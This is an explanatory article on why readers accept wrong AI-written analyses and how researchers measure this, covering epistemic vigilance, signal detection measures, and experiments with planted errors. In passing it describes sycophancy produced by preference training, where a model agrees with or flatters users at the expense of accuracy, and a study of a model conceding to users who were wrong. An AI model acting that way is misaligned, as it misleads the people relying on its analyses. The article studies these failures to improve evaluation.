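# How AI-generated content gets past critical evaluation, and how to identify the mechanisms

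## What it means for AI-written analysis to get past a critical reader

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write analyses that people use to make decisions, such as summaries of evidence, comparisons of options and reasoned recommendations. Some of these analyses are wrong, and readers sometimes accept a wrong one that they would have rejected had they seen the mistake. Researchers study how often this happens and why. Polished prose, citations, displayed reasoning or a flattering tone may make a mistake harder to notice. Readers may also have missed the same mistake in anyone's writing.

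Take an invented case. A city benefits office asks a language model whether it should stop payment on every claim that a new fraud-screening tool flags. The model produces this:

> The office receives about 20,000 claims a year, and about 1 in 100 is fraudulent. In validation, the tool flagged 90% of fraudulent claims and only 5% of honest ones. A flag is therefore correct about 95% of the time. Suspending payment on flagged claims would stop nine in ten frauds, and the few honest claimants affected could appeal to have payment restored. We recommend adopting this policy and reviewing it after six months.

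The third sentence is false. Of 20,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent, and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 19,800 honest claims, or 990. So only 180 of the 1,170 flagged claims, about 15%, are fraudulent, and an office that followed the advice would cut off 990 honest people a year to stop 180 dishonest ones.

A careful manager could still sign the analysis. She compares the 90% and the 5% with the supplier's validation report, and they match. She looks for some thought about honest claimants and finds an appeal process and a review date. The analysis confuses "the tool flags 5% of honest claims" with "5% of flagged claims are honest", and she doesn't notice because it is an easy mistake to make herself. She has every number she needs to find it, but she doesn't check whether the conclusion follows from them.

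Her effort is an instance of *critical evaluation*, a reader's attempt to decide whether an analysis is correct and well supported before accepting it. Whoever does the judging is the *evaluator*, who may be a lay reader, an expert or another AI model. *False acceptance* means judging a wrong analysis to be correct, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong analyses that evaluators accept. (A high rate can come from poor discrimination or from a general readiness to say yes, which researchers measure separately as sensitivity and criterion.)

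A *cue* is a feature that evaluators treat as a sign of quality, such as the exact percentages here or the remark about appeals. A *route* is a cue or situation and the evaluator's response to it, which together lead to false acceptance. The remark about appeals is only a cue until the manager reads it and stops thinking about honest claimants, which makes it part of a route. The same remark might lead another reader to ask how many appeals to expect, and she would then find the error.

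### Three failures, and how they differ from persuasion

A reader can wrongly accept an analysis in at least three ways. She might not check it, as when a busier manager reads only the recommendation. She might check it and miss the error, as the manager above did. Or the text might leave out what she needs to find the weakness. Suppose the supplier had measured the 5% in a city with much simpler benefit rules, and neither the analysis nor the validation report mentioned this. The manager could not have found the weakness by thinking about the text. She would have needed the supplier's data and probably a week of a statistician's time.

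These cases need different remedies. A reminder to slow down may help the manager who never checks, but it does little for someone who already reads slowly but doesn't know the difference between the two percentages, and nothing for someone who lacks the data. A researcher who records only whether people accepted the analysis cannot tell these cases apart. What a reader "could not have found" also depends on the study, because the experimenter decides how much time, background and access the evaluators have.

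All three differ from persuasion, which is a change in belief or attitude that a message causes, whether towards the truth or away from it. The manager who never checks may not have been persuaded of anything, since she had no prior view and weighed no argument. The one who checked was persuaded, but the problem was the bad argument rather than her change of mind, since a sound analysis might have moved her just as far. Where the decisive fact was out of reach, being persuaded may even have been reasonable. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes a main function of reasoning as letting listeners evaluate arguments so as to be "convinced only when appropriate". By that standard, a reader convinced by a good argument has succeeded at critical evaluation. An experiment on how far AI-written messages shift opinions therefore does not measure false acceptance unless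 the experimenter also knows which claims were wrong and asks participants to judge them.

### Epistemic vigilance

In "Epistemic Vigilance," Sperber and colleagues argue, partly on evolutionary grounds, that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. People gain enormously from what others tell them, but speakers' interests rarely match listeners' exactly, and communication would stop being worthwhile if listeners could not sort good information from bad reasonably well. They compare the process to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still track each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and grow more alert when somebody behaves oddly.

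Sperber and colleagues were replying to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, who had argued in the early 1990s that people first accept whatever they are told and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. In one of Gilbert's experiments, participants read statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, the participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true. They cite a 2005 study by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which used statements that would be informative even if false and did not find automatic acceptance. On their account, vigilance takes effort, and people put little effort into it when a matter is irrelevant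 to them.

A listener evaluates both the source and the content. She asks whether the speaker is competent and means well, but she checks the content less thoroughly, because nobody compares a statement with everything they know. Understanding a sentence brings a few related beliefs to mind, and the listener begins to doubt the sentence if it clashes with one of them. This fits the benefits manager quite well. Reading about flagged claims would remind her of what she knows about claims and appeals, and none of that contradicts the false sentence. The contradiction appears only when somebody turns the percentages into counts.

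The 2010 paper synthesizes work from several fields and proposes a research programme rather than arguing for each part in detail. It also concerns communication between people, with deception as the main danger. Language model errors fit that account poorly. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) points out that a model can produce a confident falsehood without intending to deceive anyone, so a reader who looks for a motive will not find one in the model.

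### Maynard's hypothesis

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (January 2026), Maynard builds on this mismatch, proposing that language models may bypass vigilance without deceiving anybody, because of properties they really have. Their text is fluent and helpful, and they have no personal stake in whether the reader believes it. In a person, these properties are informative because they are hard to produce. Someone who writes clearly about screening statistics has usually had to understand them first, and someone who hasn't will often hesitate or misuse a term. A model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Maynard calls such properties "honest non-signals" because the model does have them, but they don't carry the information they would in a person.

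Maynard answers the objection that people already know how to discount claims that take little effort to make, as they do with advertising. He argues that advertising looks low-effort and has a visible motive, whereas a model's answer looks as though it took work, fits the reader's question, and earns the model no commission. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how closely fluency tracks accuracy in human writing, and how much less closely it does so in a model's. Maynard measures neither, and competent people also make mistakes in good prose. His argument concerns systems that developers currently optimise to be fluent, helpful and satisfying, and he does not claim that models must be built this way.

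He names four mechanisms and does not regard the list as complete:

- Readers tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth, and a model's text is easy to read whether or not it is accurate.
- A warm and knowledgeable manner would mark a person as a trustworthy expert, but a model has nothing at stake and often shows no limits to its competence.
- Users ask the model whether an argument is good or a source reliable, and so hand over the evaluation itself.
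- Training on people's preferences produces *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, without the outward signs of a calculating flatterer.

This training is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then show people several of its answers to the same request and ask which is better. They usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer a wrong answer because it reads well or agrees with them, training pushes the model towards more answers of that kind. A separate empirical literature examines how far this happens in practice.

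Maynard also expects the effect to weaken under some conditions. Readers should be more watchful when they have been warned that the system may be unreliable or misleading, and when they deliberate over a decision they know is consequential. Repeated, clear feedback about a model's errors should teach some scepticism, although many errors are never discovered. Strong knowledge of a narrow field should also help, as should comparing the output with other sources. These conditions make the hypothesis easier to test, except for the one about expertise. Elsewhere in the paper, Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be *more* vulnerable, because they use the systems more, trust their own ability to catch mistakes and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. He distinguishes this general sophistication from expertise in a narrow field, but unless researchers say beforehand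 which of the two a study measures, almost any result for experts would fit the hypothesis.

He presents the account as a hypothesis and says nobody has tested it directly. The most striking evidence he cites is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models. He reports that AI-written messages in the study changed attitudes more than human-written ones, but notes that short-term attitude change is not the same as bypassed evaluation. Shao is similarly cautious about the idea that fluency and an authoritative tone make AI errors persuasive, writing that it "still warrants empirical validation".

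### How many errors readers miss in human writing

A more ordinary explanation for false acceptance is that errors are hard to find, whoever wrote the text. Medical journals have tested this on their own reviewers with *planted errors*, mistakes that researchers put into a text to see whether evaluators find them.

The largest set of data comes from the BMJ, a leading general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised their origin, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They told reviewers that the papers were part of a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 of the journal's reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.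 Roughly seven in ten major errors went unreported.

Training made little difference. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 3.14 for those who had studied a self-taught package and 2.96 for those who had attended a one-day workshop. The benefit was no longer apparent about six months after the training. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence on health care, similarly found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

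Reviewers can miss most of a paper's errors and still reject it. The untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine errors in the second paper, yet 76% recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right verdict for a paper that bad. One serious flaw is enough to reject a paper, and some reviewers may have stopped looking once they found one. A reviewer in another BMJ experiment, which used eight planted errors, described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look further if the editors wished. The number of errors missed therefore overstates how often reviewers are fooled. About a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejection, though some of them asked for major revisions. Missed errors and lenient verdicts did tend to go together. In each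 of the three papers, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Cues also influenced reviewers here, although no AI was involved. Some reviewers found through literature searches that the test papers were based on published articles. Schroter and colleagues report that these reviewers either assumed the papers were good or suspected tampering and looked harder.

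Readers are no better at catching errors that nobody planted. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested 260 readers, half of them medical students, on a published report of a heart trial. The report contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or results that cannot both be true. In one table, a value fell from 1546 to 1539 but the printed change was −29.3. Although the researchers asked readers to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies, readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Those who recorded their time spent a median of 20 minutes. Only 30% later described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, and many said they had been reading for the conclusions or comparing the two groups. Some of the discrepancies were therefore missed because readers did not really check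 for them, even when instructed to, rather than because they checked and failed.

If evaluators in an experiment miss 70% of the errors in AI-written analyses, that number alone is no evidence for Maynard's hypothesis, since BMJ reviewers missed about as many in papers by human authors. For the hypothesis to hold, readers must miss more errors of equal difficulty in a model's text than in a person's, because a person's mistakes more often come with clumsy writing that gives them away. The BMJ studies are an imperfect baseline for that comparison because the researchers inserted errors into papers that had already been edited and published, so the mistakes appeared in competent prose, much as a model's do. Cole and colleagues used discrepancies that arose naturally, but these were in tables of numbers, where fluency can hardly matter.

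## Measuring how often wrong analysis is accepted

To find out whether readers miss more errors in a model's text than in a person's, a researcher needs analyses from both that she already knows to be right or wrong. She asks evaluators to accept or reject each analysis, then counts how often they accept a wrong one. Many studies of AI instead collect easier measures that don't show this rate, such as ratings of how much people trust the system or counts of how often they follow it.

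### What trust ratings and agreement leave out

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can trust the system". *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested the one AI researchers use most, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. The study's 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The questionnaire is supposed to measure one thing, but the answers fitted two scales better, one for trust and one for distrust. A person can score fairly high on both, which a single average hides. Other researchers write their own questions, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that nobody has validated these.

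A better questionnaire would still measure attitudes, which often differ from behaviour. The same survey found several experiments in which ratings and behaviour diverged. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported less trust in AI systems than in human experts but relied on the AI more, largely because it was easy to reach and they could use it anonymously. The right rating is also unclear. If a chatbot is correct 80% of the time, 5 out of 7 might be too much trust or too little. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) raises this problem about studies that compare ratings with a system's reliability.

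Counting how often people agree with the AI at least records behaviour, but it combines acceptance of correct answers with acceptance of wrong ones, known as false acceptance. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or wrong. Sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. These two effects of sources would partly cancel in a count of overall agreement, so sources could appear to have no effect even though they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

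*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from how hard it is to tell cases apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception and diagnosis, provides a standard way to separate the two.

### Four outcomes and two measures

Every judgement has one of four outcomes:

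| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis is correct | Hit | False rejection |
| Analysis is wrong | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of correct analyses that evaluators accept, and so the counterpart of the false acceptance rate. (Papers on AI also call false acceptance "overreliance", "misjudgment" or a "false alarm". Some reverse the scheme and call it a hit when the evaluator finds an error, so it is worth checking before comparing numbers.)

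The false acceptance rate means little without the hit rate, since an evaluator who rejects everything never accepts a wrong analysis. Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each analysis gives the evaluator an impression of how correct it is, and that these impressions follow one bell-shaped distribution for correct analyses and another for wrong ones. Correct analyses make a better impression on average, but the distributions overlap. The evaluator accepts any analysis whose impression exceeds a threshold.

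*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines in units of standard deviation. *Criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

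c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the evaluator accepts wrong analyses as readily as correct ones. A negative c means the evaluator tends to accept analyses, whether correct or wrong, and a positive c means the evaluator tends to reject them.

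Suppose a benefits manager accepts 84% of correct analyses and 50% of wrong ones, while her colleague accepts 50% of correct analyses and 16% of wrong ones. If half the analyses are wrong, she agrees with the AI 67% of the time and he agrees 33% of the time. Both have a d′ of 1, and both judge 67% of the analyses correctly. They differ only in c, which is −0.5 for her and +0.5 for him. A warning that AI makes mistakes might lead her to accept as few analyses as he does without making her any better at telling wrong analyses from correct ones.

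The same measures work when the evaluator is an AI model. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measures how often models concede to a user who disputes their answer. When users appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 5% of those who were wrong and 56% of those who were right. When users persisted instead, it conceded to 21% and 83%. Although it conceded to wrong users about four times as often under persistence, its ability to distinguish them from right users was the same, with a d′ of 1.72 in both cases. Only its threshold for conceding changed, with c falling from 0.73 to −0.07.

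A readiness to accept analysis is not necessarily a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that in signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how harmful or beneficial each outcome is. An office that can easily reverse a decision can reasonably accept analysis more readily than one that is about to cut off people's income.

The formulas fail when somebody accepts all or none of the analyses of one kind, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. A person who accepts none of four wrong analyses has a corrected false acceptance rate of 0.5 in 5, or 10%. With so few items, the correction largely determines the result, so researchers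 often pool judgements across people. The formulas also assume that impressions of correct and wrong analyses vary equally, and a single pair of rates cannot test this assumption.

### Five ways of explaining an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment well suited to this method. The researchers had the model DeepSeek R1 answer mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. They recruited high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were wrong. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

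The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw DeepSeek R1's *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text it had written before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation from a second model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The last saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect.

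Palod and colleagues report precision, recall and accuracy but not d′ or c. These figures are enough to work out the underlying counts. In the two-sided condition, recall (the hit rate) was 67.7%, so participants accepted 65 of the 96 correct answers. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 59.1%, which is 65 of 110. Participants therefore accepted 110 − 65 = 45 wrong answers. They rejected the other 51 wrong answers, so they judged 65 + 51 = 116 of 192 answers correctly, which matches the reported accuracy of 60.4%. The table gives the results of this arithmetic for all five conditions.

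| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 56 of 92 | 49 of 92 | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 72 of 96 | 56 of 96 | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 73 of 96 | 53 of 96 | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 62 of 96 | 50 of 96 | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Two-sided explanation | 65 of 96 | 45 of 96 | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

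(The counts imply 23 or 24 people per condition rather than 25. Another table in the paper rests on slightly different counts and gives false acceptance rates of 54.2%, 58.0%, 54.0%, 51.0% and 46.9%, in the same order.)

These people were poor judges in every condition. Given the answer alone, those who didn't immediately know how to solve a problem were right about 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers wanted this, because participants who could solve the problems would not have needed an explanation. But it means the results apply to readers who cannot easily check an answer themselves, unlike the benefits manager, who had every number she needed.

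The table also shows why overall agreement is a poor measure. According to the paper, participants who saw the answer alone and those who saw a two-sided explanation accepted the same share of answers, 57.3%. But those who saw the explanation accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

### Did the traces persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not these are correct. People were more willing to accept an answer when they saw a trace (c = −0.42) than when they saw the answer alone (c = −0.18), which supports "persuasive". But they were also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with a trace (d′ = 0.58, the highest of the five conditions) than without one (d′ = 0.19), which does not support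 "not informative".

With a trace, participants accepted 76% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and by only 2 points for wrong ones. On the paper's alternative counts, acceptance of wrong answers did not rise at all. If traces had only made people more willing to accept answers, d′ would have stayed at 0.19 while c fell to −0.42, and participants would have accepted about 70% of the correct answers and 63% of the wrong ones.

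*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of when language models apply a user's stored preferences, suggests a rule of thumb. Hits and false alarms rising together tend to indicate a change in readiness, while false alarms rising as hits fall tend to indicate lost sensitivity. Both rates rose with a trace, so the rule points to a change in readiness. This can give the wrong impression because the rule ignores how much each rate rose, and here the difference was large.

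The experiment was also too small to establish the opposite conclusion. With about 96 wrong answers per condition, the difference between two false acceptance rates is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and the largest difference in the table is 11 points. The trace raised d′ by 0.38 ± 0.52 and lowered c by 0.24 ± 0.26. These margins treat every judgement as independent, but each person made several, so the true margins are probably wider. The data are compatible with traces helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones, making readers more willing to accept any answer, or both.

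The evidence for two-sided explanations is a little better, but fragile. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, Palod and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). This was one of four comparisons on wrong answers, so a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. In the paper's simpler calculation of the same difference, the interval includes zero. Acceptance of wrong answers did not differ significantly between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone (p = 0.156), although overall accuracy did (p = 0.032).

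Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanation the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its d′ was about the same as the trace's, and accuracy was identical in the two conditions. Unlike the trace, it didn't make people readier to accept an answer than they had been with the answer alone. The objections may have helped people judge the answers. In the paper's worked example, the answer was correct, and the reasons against it were mostly hypothetical mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution. If objections to wrong answers were more specific, an attentive reader could have used the difference, but the researchers didn't test this.

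Participants' opinions of the explanations would have been a bad guide to how accurately they judged the answers. After each item, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the time for traces, although the one-sided explanations came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time.

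People sometimes resist AI advice rather than accept too much of it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in which people detected skin cancer, deepfakes or deceptive reviews with advice from an AI. When the AI contradicted their own judgement, people adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, d′ is about 0.43, similar to the science experiment, but c is about +0.63. People were poor at telling right from wrong in both studies, but here they tended to reject advice that contradicted their own opinion, whereas in the science experiment they tended to accept answers to problems they couldn't solve. Across 16 conditions, adding explanations did not consistently raise or lower d′ or c. Most of the advice was a label or a probability rather than a written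 analysis, so these results are weak evidence about how people judge prose.

### How the share of wrong answers changes the result

The headline measure in the paper by Palod and colleagues is "false trust", which they define as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* answers that people accept. These are as easy to confuse as the two percentages in the benefits office's analysis. False trust depends on the *base rate*, which here means how many of the answers were wrong to begin with. If b is that share, then:

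false trust = (b × false acceptance rate) ÷ [b × false acceptance rate + (1 − b) × hit rate]

With the one-sided explanation, people accepted 75% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so false trust was about 44%. If only a tenth had been wrong and people had judged the same way, it would have been about 8%. Accepting every answer without reading it would give false trust of 50% in the first case and 10% in the second, so the evaluators did only slightly better than that in both cases.

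Neither number measures what would happen outside the experiment, because people probably wouldn't judge exactly as they did in it. Users who learn that a system is usually right tend to check less carefully, and participants who notice that it is often wrong may become suspicious. Researchers still have good reason to include many wrong answers, because if only a tenth were wrong, a participant who judged eight answers would see fewer than one wrong answer on average.

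False trust can also rank conditions differently from the false acceptance rate. Palod and colleagues report false trust of 47.3% for the answer alone, 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 41.9% for the trace, although they write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. People who saw an explanation accepted slightly more wrong answers but many more correct ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other conditions had the same limitation.

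False trust, calculated with a realistic base rate, shows how far someone can rely on the answers she has accepted. To test whether a feature of the text helps errors get past evaluators, researchers need the false acceptance rate and the hit rate, which they use to calculate d′ and c.

Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. In the experiment, people judged 60% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 58% with one-sided ones. If only a tenth of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged 66% correctly with two-sided explanations and 72% with one-sided ones. Accepting answers readily improves accuracy when nearly all of them are correct, as Berger and colleagues also find in their model of people whose AI adviser is more accurate than they are. An experimenter could therefore make either type of explanation look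 better by choosing how many wrong answers to include.

### What people do before they decide

Some researchers record how evaluators check an answer, including how long they take, which sources they open and what they ask. These records help distinguish readers who never checked from those who checked and missed the error. But studies that measure checking often provide little evidence about how often evaluators detect errors, and vice versa.

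Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Of the 368,644 replies that followed a claim the user could have questioned, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. Biswas and Lin caution that this does not measure successful verification, since the transcripts don't show who was right. Users who wrongly "correct" an accurate answer count as scrutinising it. The records also contain no clicks, so users who open a source, confirm the claim and move on count as accepting it.

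In an experiment, the researchers know which answers are wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. People who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but opening ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy. The choice of questions may explain this. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict, and they took each of the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answer in search results, so anyone who searched could easily have found the same mistake and felt reassured. Yazan and colleagues also cite five earlier experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate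 false or misleading news articles as true.

Participants in that study chose whether to check, so the results cannot show what checking causes. People may look something up because they know little about it or because the answer already seems suspicious. Checking also depends on habit, as Yazan and colleagues found that some people always checked and others never did. Biswas and Lin found a similar concentration in real conversations, with users questioning at least 71% of the answers in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations.

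Time and mouse movements are even harder to interpret. In the study by Cole and colleagues, readers typically spent about 20 minutes on the heart trial report and still missed nearly all of its discrepancies. A long reading time can reflect care, confusion or an interruption. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses logs of copying, pasting and scrolling to look for signs that people depend too heavily on a model. In its trip-planning task, people with high overreliance and people with low overreliance both showed patterns that included copying and pasting.

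Even a correct rejection doesn't prove that somebody found the error. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the answer rejected 47% of the wrong answers, but they also rejected 39% of the correct ones, so many of the correct rejections were probably guesses. The simplest remedy is to ask evaluators to mark the statement they think is wrong and explain why. A manager might rightly reject the fraud-screening analysis without finding the error, just because she dislikes automated decisions. If she points to the 95% and works out the 1,170 flagged claims, she has found it, however long it took her.

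## Changing one feature while holding the content fixed

Suppose readers accept 55% of the wrong analyses in polished prose and 45% of those in plain prose. Polish may have caused the difference, but the polished analyses may also have contained subtler errors, or recommended things that readers already wanted. To rule out these other explanations, a researcher writes each analysis twice, with the same claims and the same mistake, and changes only the feature she suspects. The two versions are a *matched pair*. She then randomly assigns each reader one version, so that the two groups of readers don't differ systematically.

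Random assignment accounts for differences between readers but not between texts. As *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains, researchers usually want to know the effect of one feature but can randomise only whole texts. If the polished version of a text is also longer and more certain, the experiment measures the combined effect of all three differences. Researchers therefore put most of their work into preparing the texts.

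### Planting the errors

The researcher starts with analyses whose correct conclusion she can verify independently, by calculation or from a source document. She also has to check her answer key. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models review hardware designs, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source until the researchers audited the simulations that served as the answer key.

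Take a clinic that is deciding whether to send patients text reminders. It schedules 4,000 appointments a year, patients miss 20% of them, and in a trial reminders cut this to 15%. Reminders would therefore save 200 appointments a year, worth £12,000 at £60 each, but the service costs £15,000. A correct analysis would advise the clinic not to buy it. The researcher can reverse that advice with any of three planted errors:

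- **Fact.** The analysis reports that missed appointments fell to 10%, and correctly calculates a saving of £24,000 from that figure.
- **Inference.** The analysis notes that missed appointments fell by a quarter, then takes a quarter of all 4,000 appointments and arrives at a saving of £60,000.
- **Omission.** The analysis counts the £5,000 licence fee and leaves out the £10,000 support charge in the same contract.

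Readers can find the inference error from the text alone. Patients miss only 800 appointments a year, so reminders cannot save 1,000. Readers need the trial report and the contract to find the other two errors, so the researcher has to supply both.

Planting several kinds of error is useful because readers find some much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers one AI explanation that justified a moral judgement about a pictured situation. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of those with no error.

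Park and colleagues followed fixed rules to plant errors. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence on which the conclusion depended and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. Two annotators inspected 120 of the altered explanations and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended extra error in 3.3%. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* also planted errors systematically, putting ten into each of five medical papers by violating the published reporting guidelines for that type of study. The full list of errors is published.

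Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, twelve AI models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs. The researchers suggest that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. Human readers of prose may behave differently, but a single wrong number planted in an otherwise careful analysis may also be easier to find than a natural error. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) recommends basing planted errors on a classification of known errors, and on how often each type occurs and how visible it is. For AI-written analysis, this means first collecting real mistakes from models, then planting errors of the same kinds in the same proportions.

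The recommendations also need balancing. If every wrong analysis favours buying something and every correct one advises against it, readers who like buying things will look gullible. A conclusion can affect whether people report errors. When Park and colleagues showed people explanations without planted errors, 4% reported an error if the final judgement matched the benchmark's moral label, and 27% did if it contradicted the label.

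### Writing and checking the pair

Here is the clinic analysis with the inference error, in a polished version of 100 words:

> The clinic schedules 4,000 appointments a year, and patients miss one in five. In a six-month trial, text reminders cut the missed share from 20% to 15%, a reduction of a quarter. Extending reminders to every patient would therefore save about 1,000 appointments a year. Because each missed appointment costs the clinic roughly £60 in idle staff time, this would save about £60,000 a year, more than the service's annual cost of £15,000. Some patients may still forget, but the case does not depend on perfect attendance. We recommend sending reminders to all patients.

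The plainer version also has 100 words:

> The clinic has 4,000 appointments a year. Patients miss one in five. A trial of text reminders lasted six months. The reminders cut the missed share from 20% to 15%. That is a quarter less. So if every patient got reminders, they would save about 1,000 appointments a year. A missed appointment costs the clinic roughly £60 in idle staff time. So the saving would be about £60,000 a year. The service costs £15,000 a year to run, which is less. Some patients may still forget. But the case does not need perfect attendance. We recommend reminders for all patients.

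Both versions contain the same numbers in the same order, the same false step and the same four hedges ("about" twice, "roughly" and "may"). The polished version has six sentences and the plain one has twelve. Many readers will find the shorter sentences easier to read, so the pair tests a professional-looking style, and a researcher studying ease of reading would need a different pair. The plain version also puts "That is a quarter less" in its own sentence just before the mistake, where a reader might be more likely to pause.

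The researcher then lists every claim in the two versions, including each number, comparison, causal statement, hedge and recommendation. For each one, independent checkers who don't know what the experiment is about say whether the versions make the same claim, one makes it more strongly, or one leaves it out. The checkers see the versions in random order, labeled "Text A" and "Text B".

Several people should check each pair, because people disagree about certainty in particular. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty. Agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researcher should rewrite any pair in which the checkers consistently tend to pick the same text as more certain.

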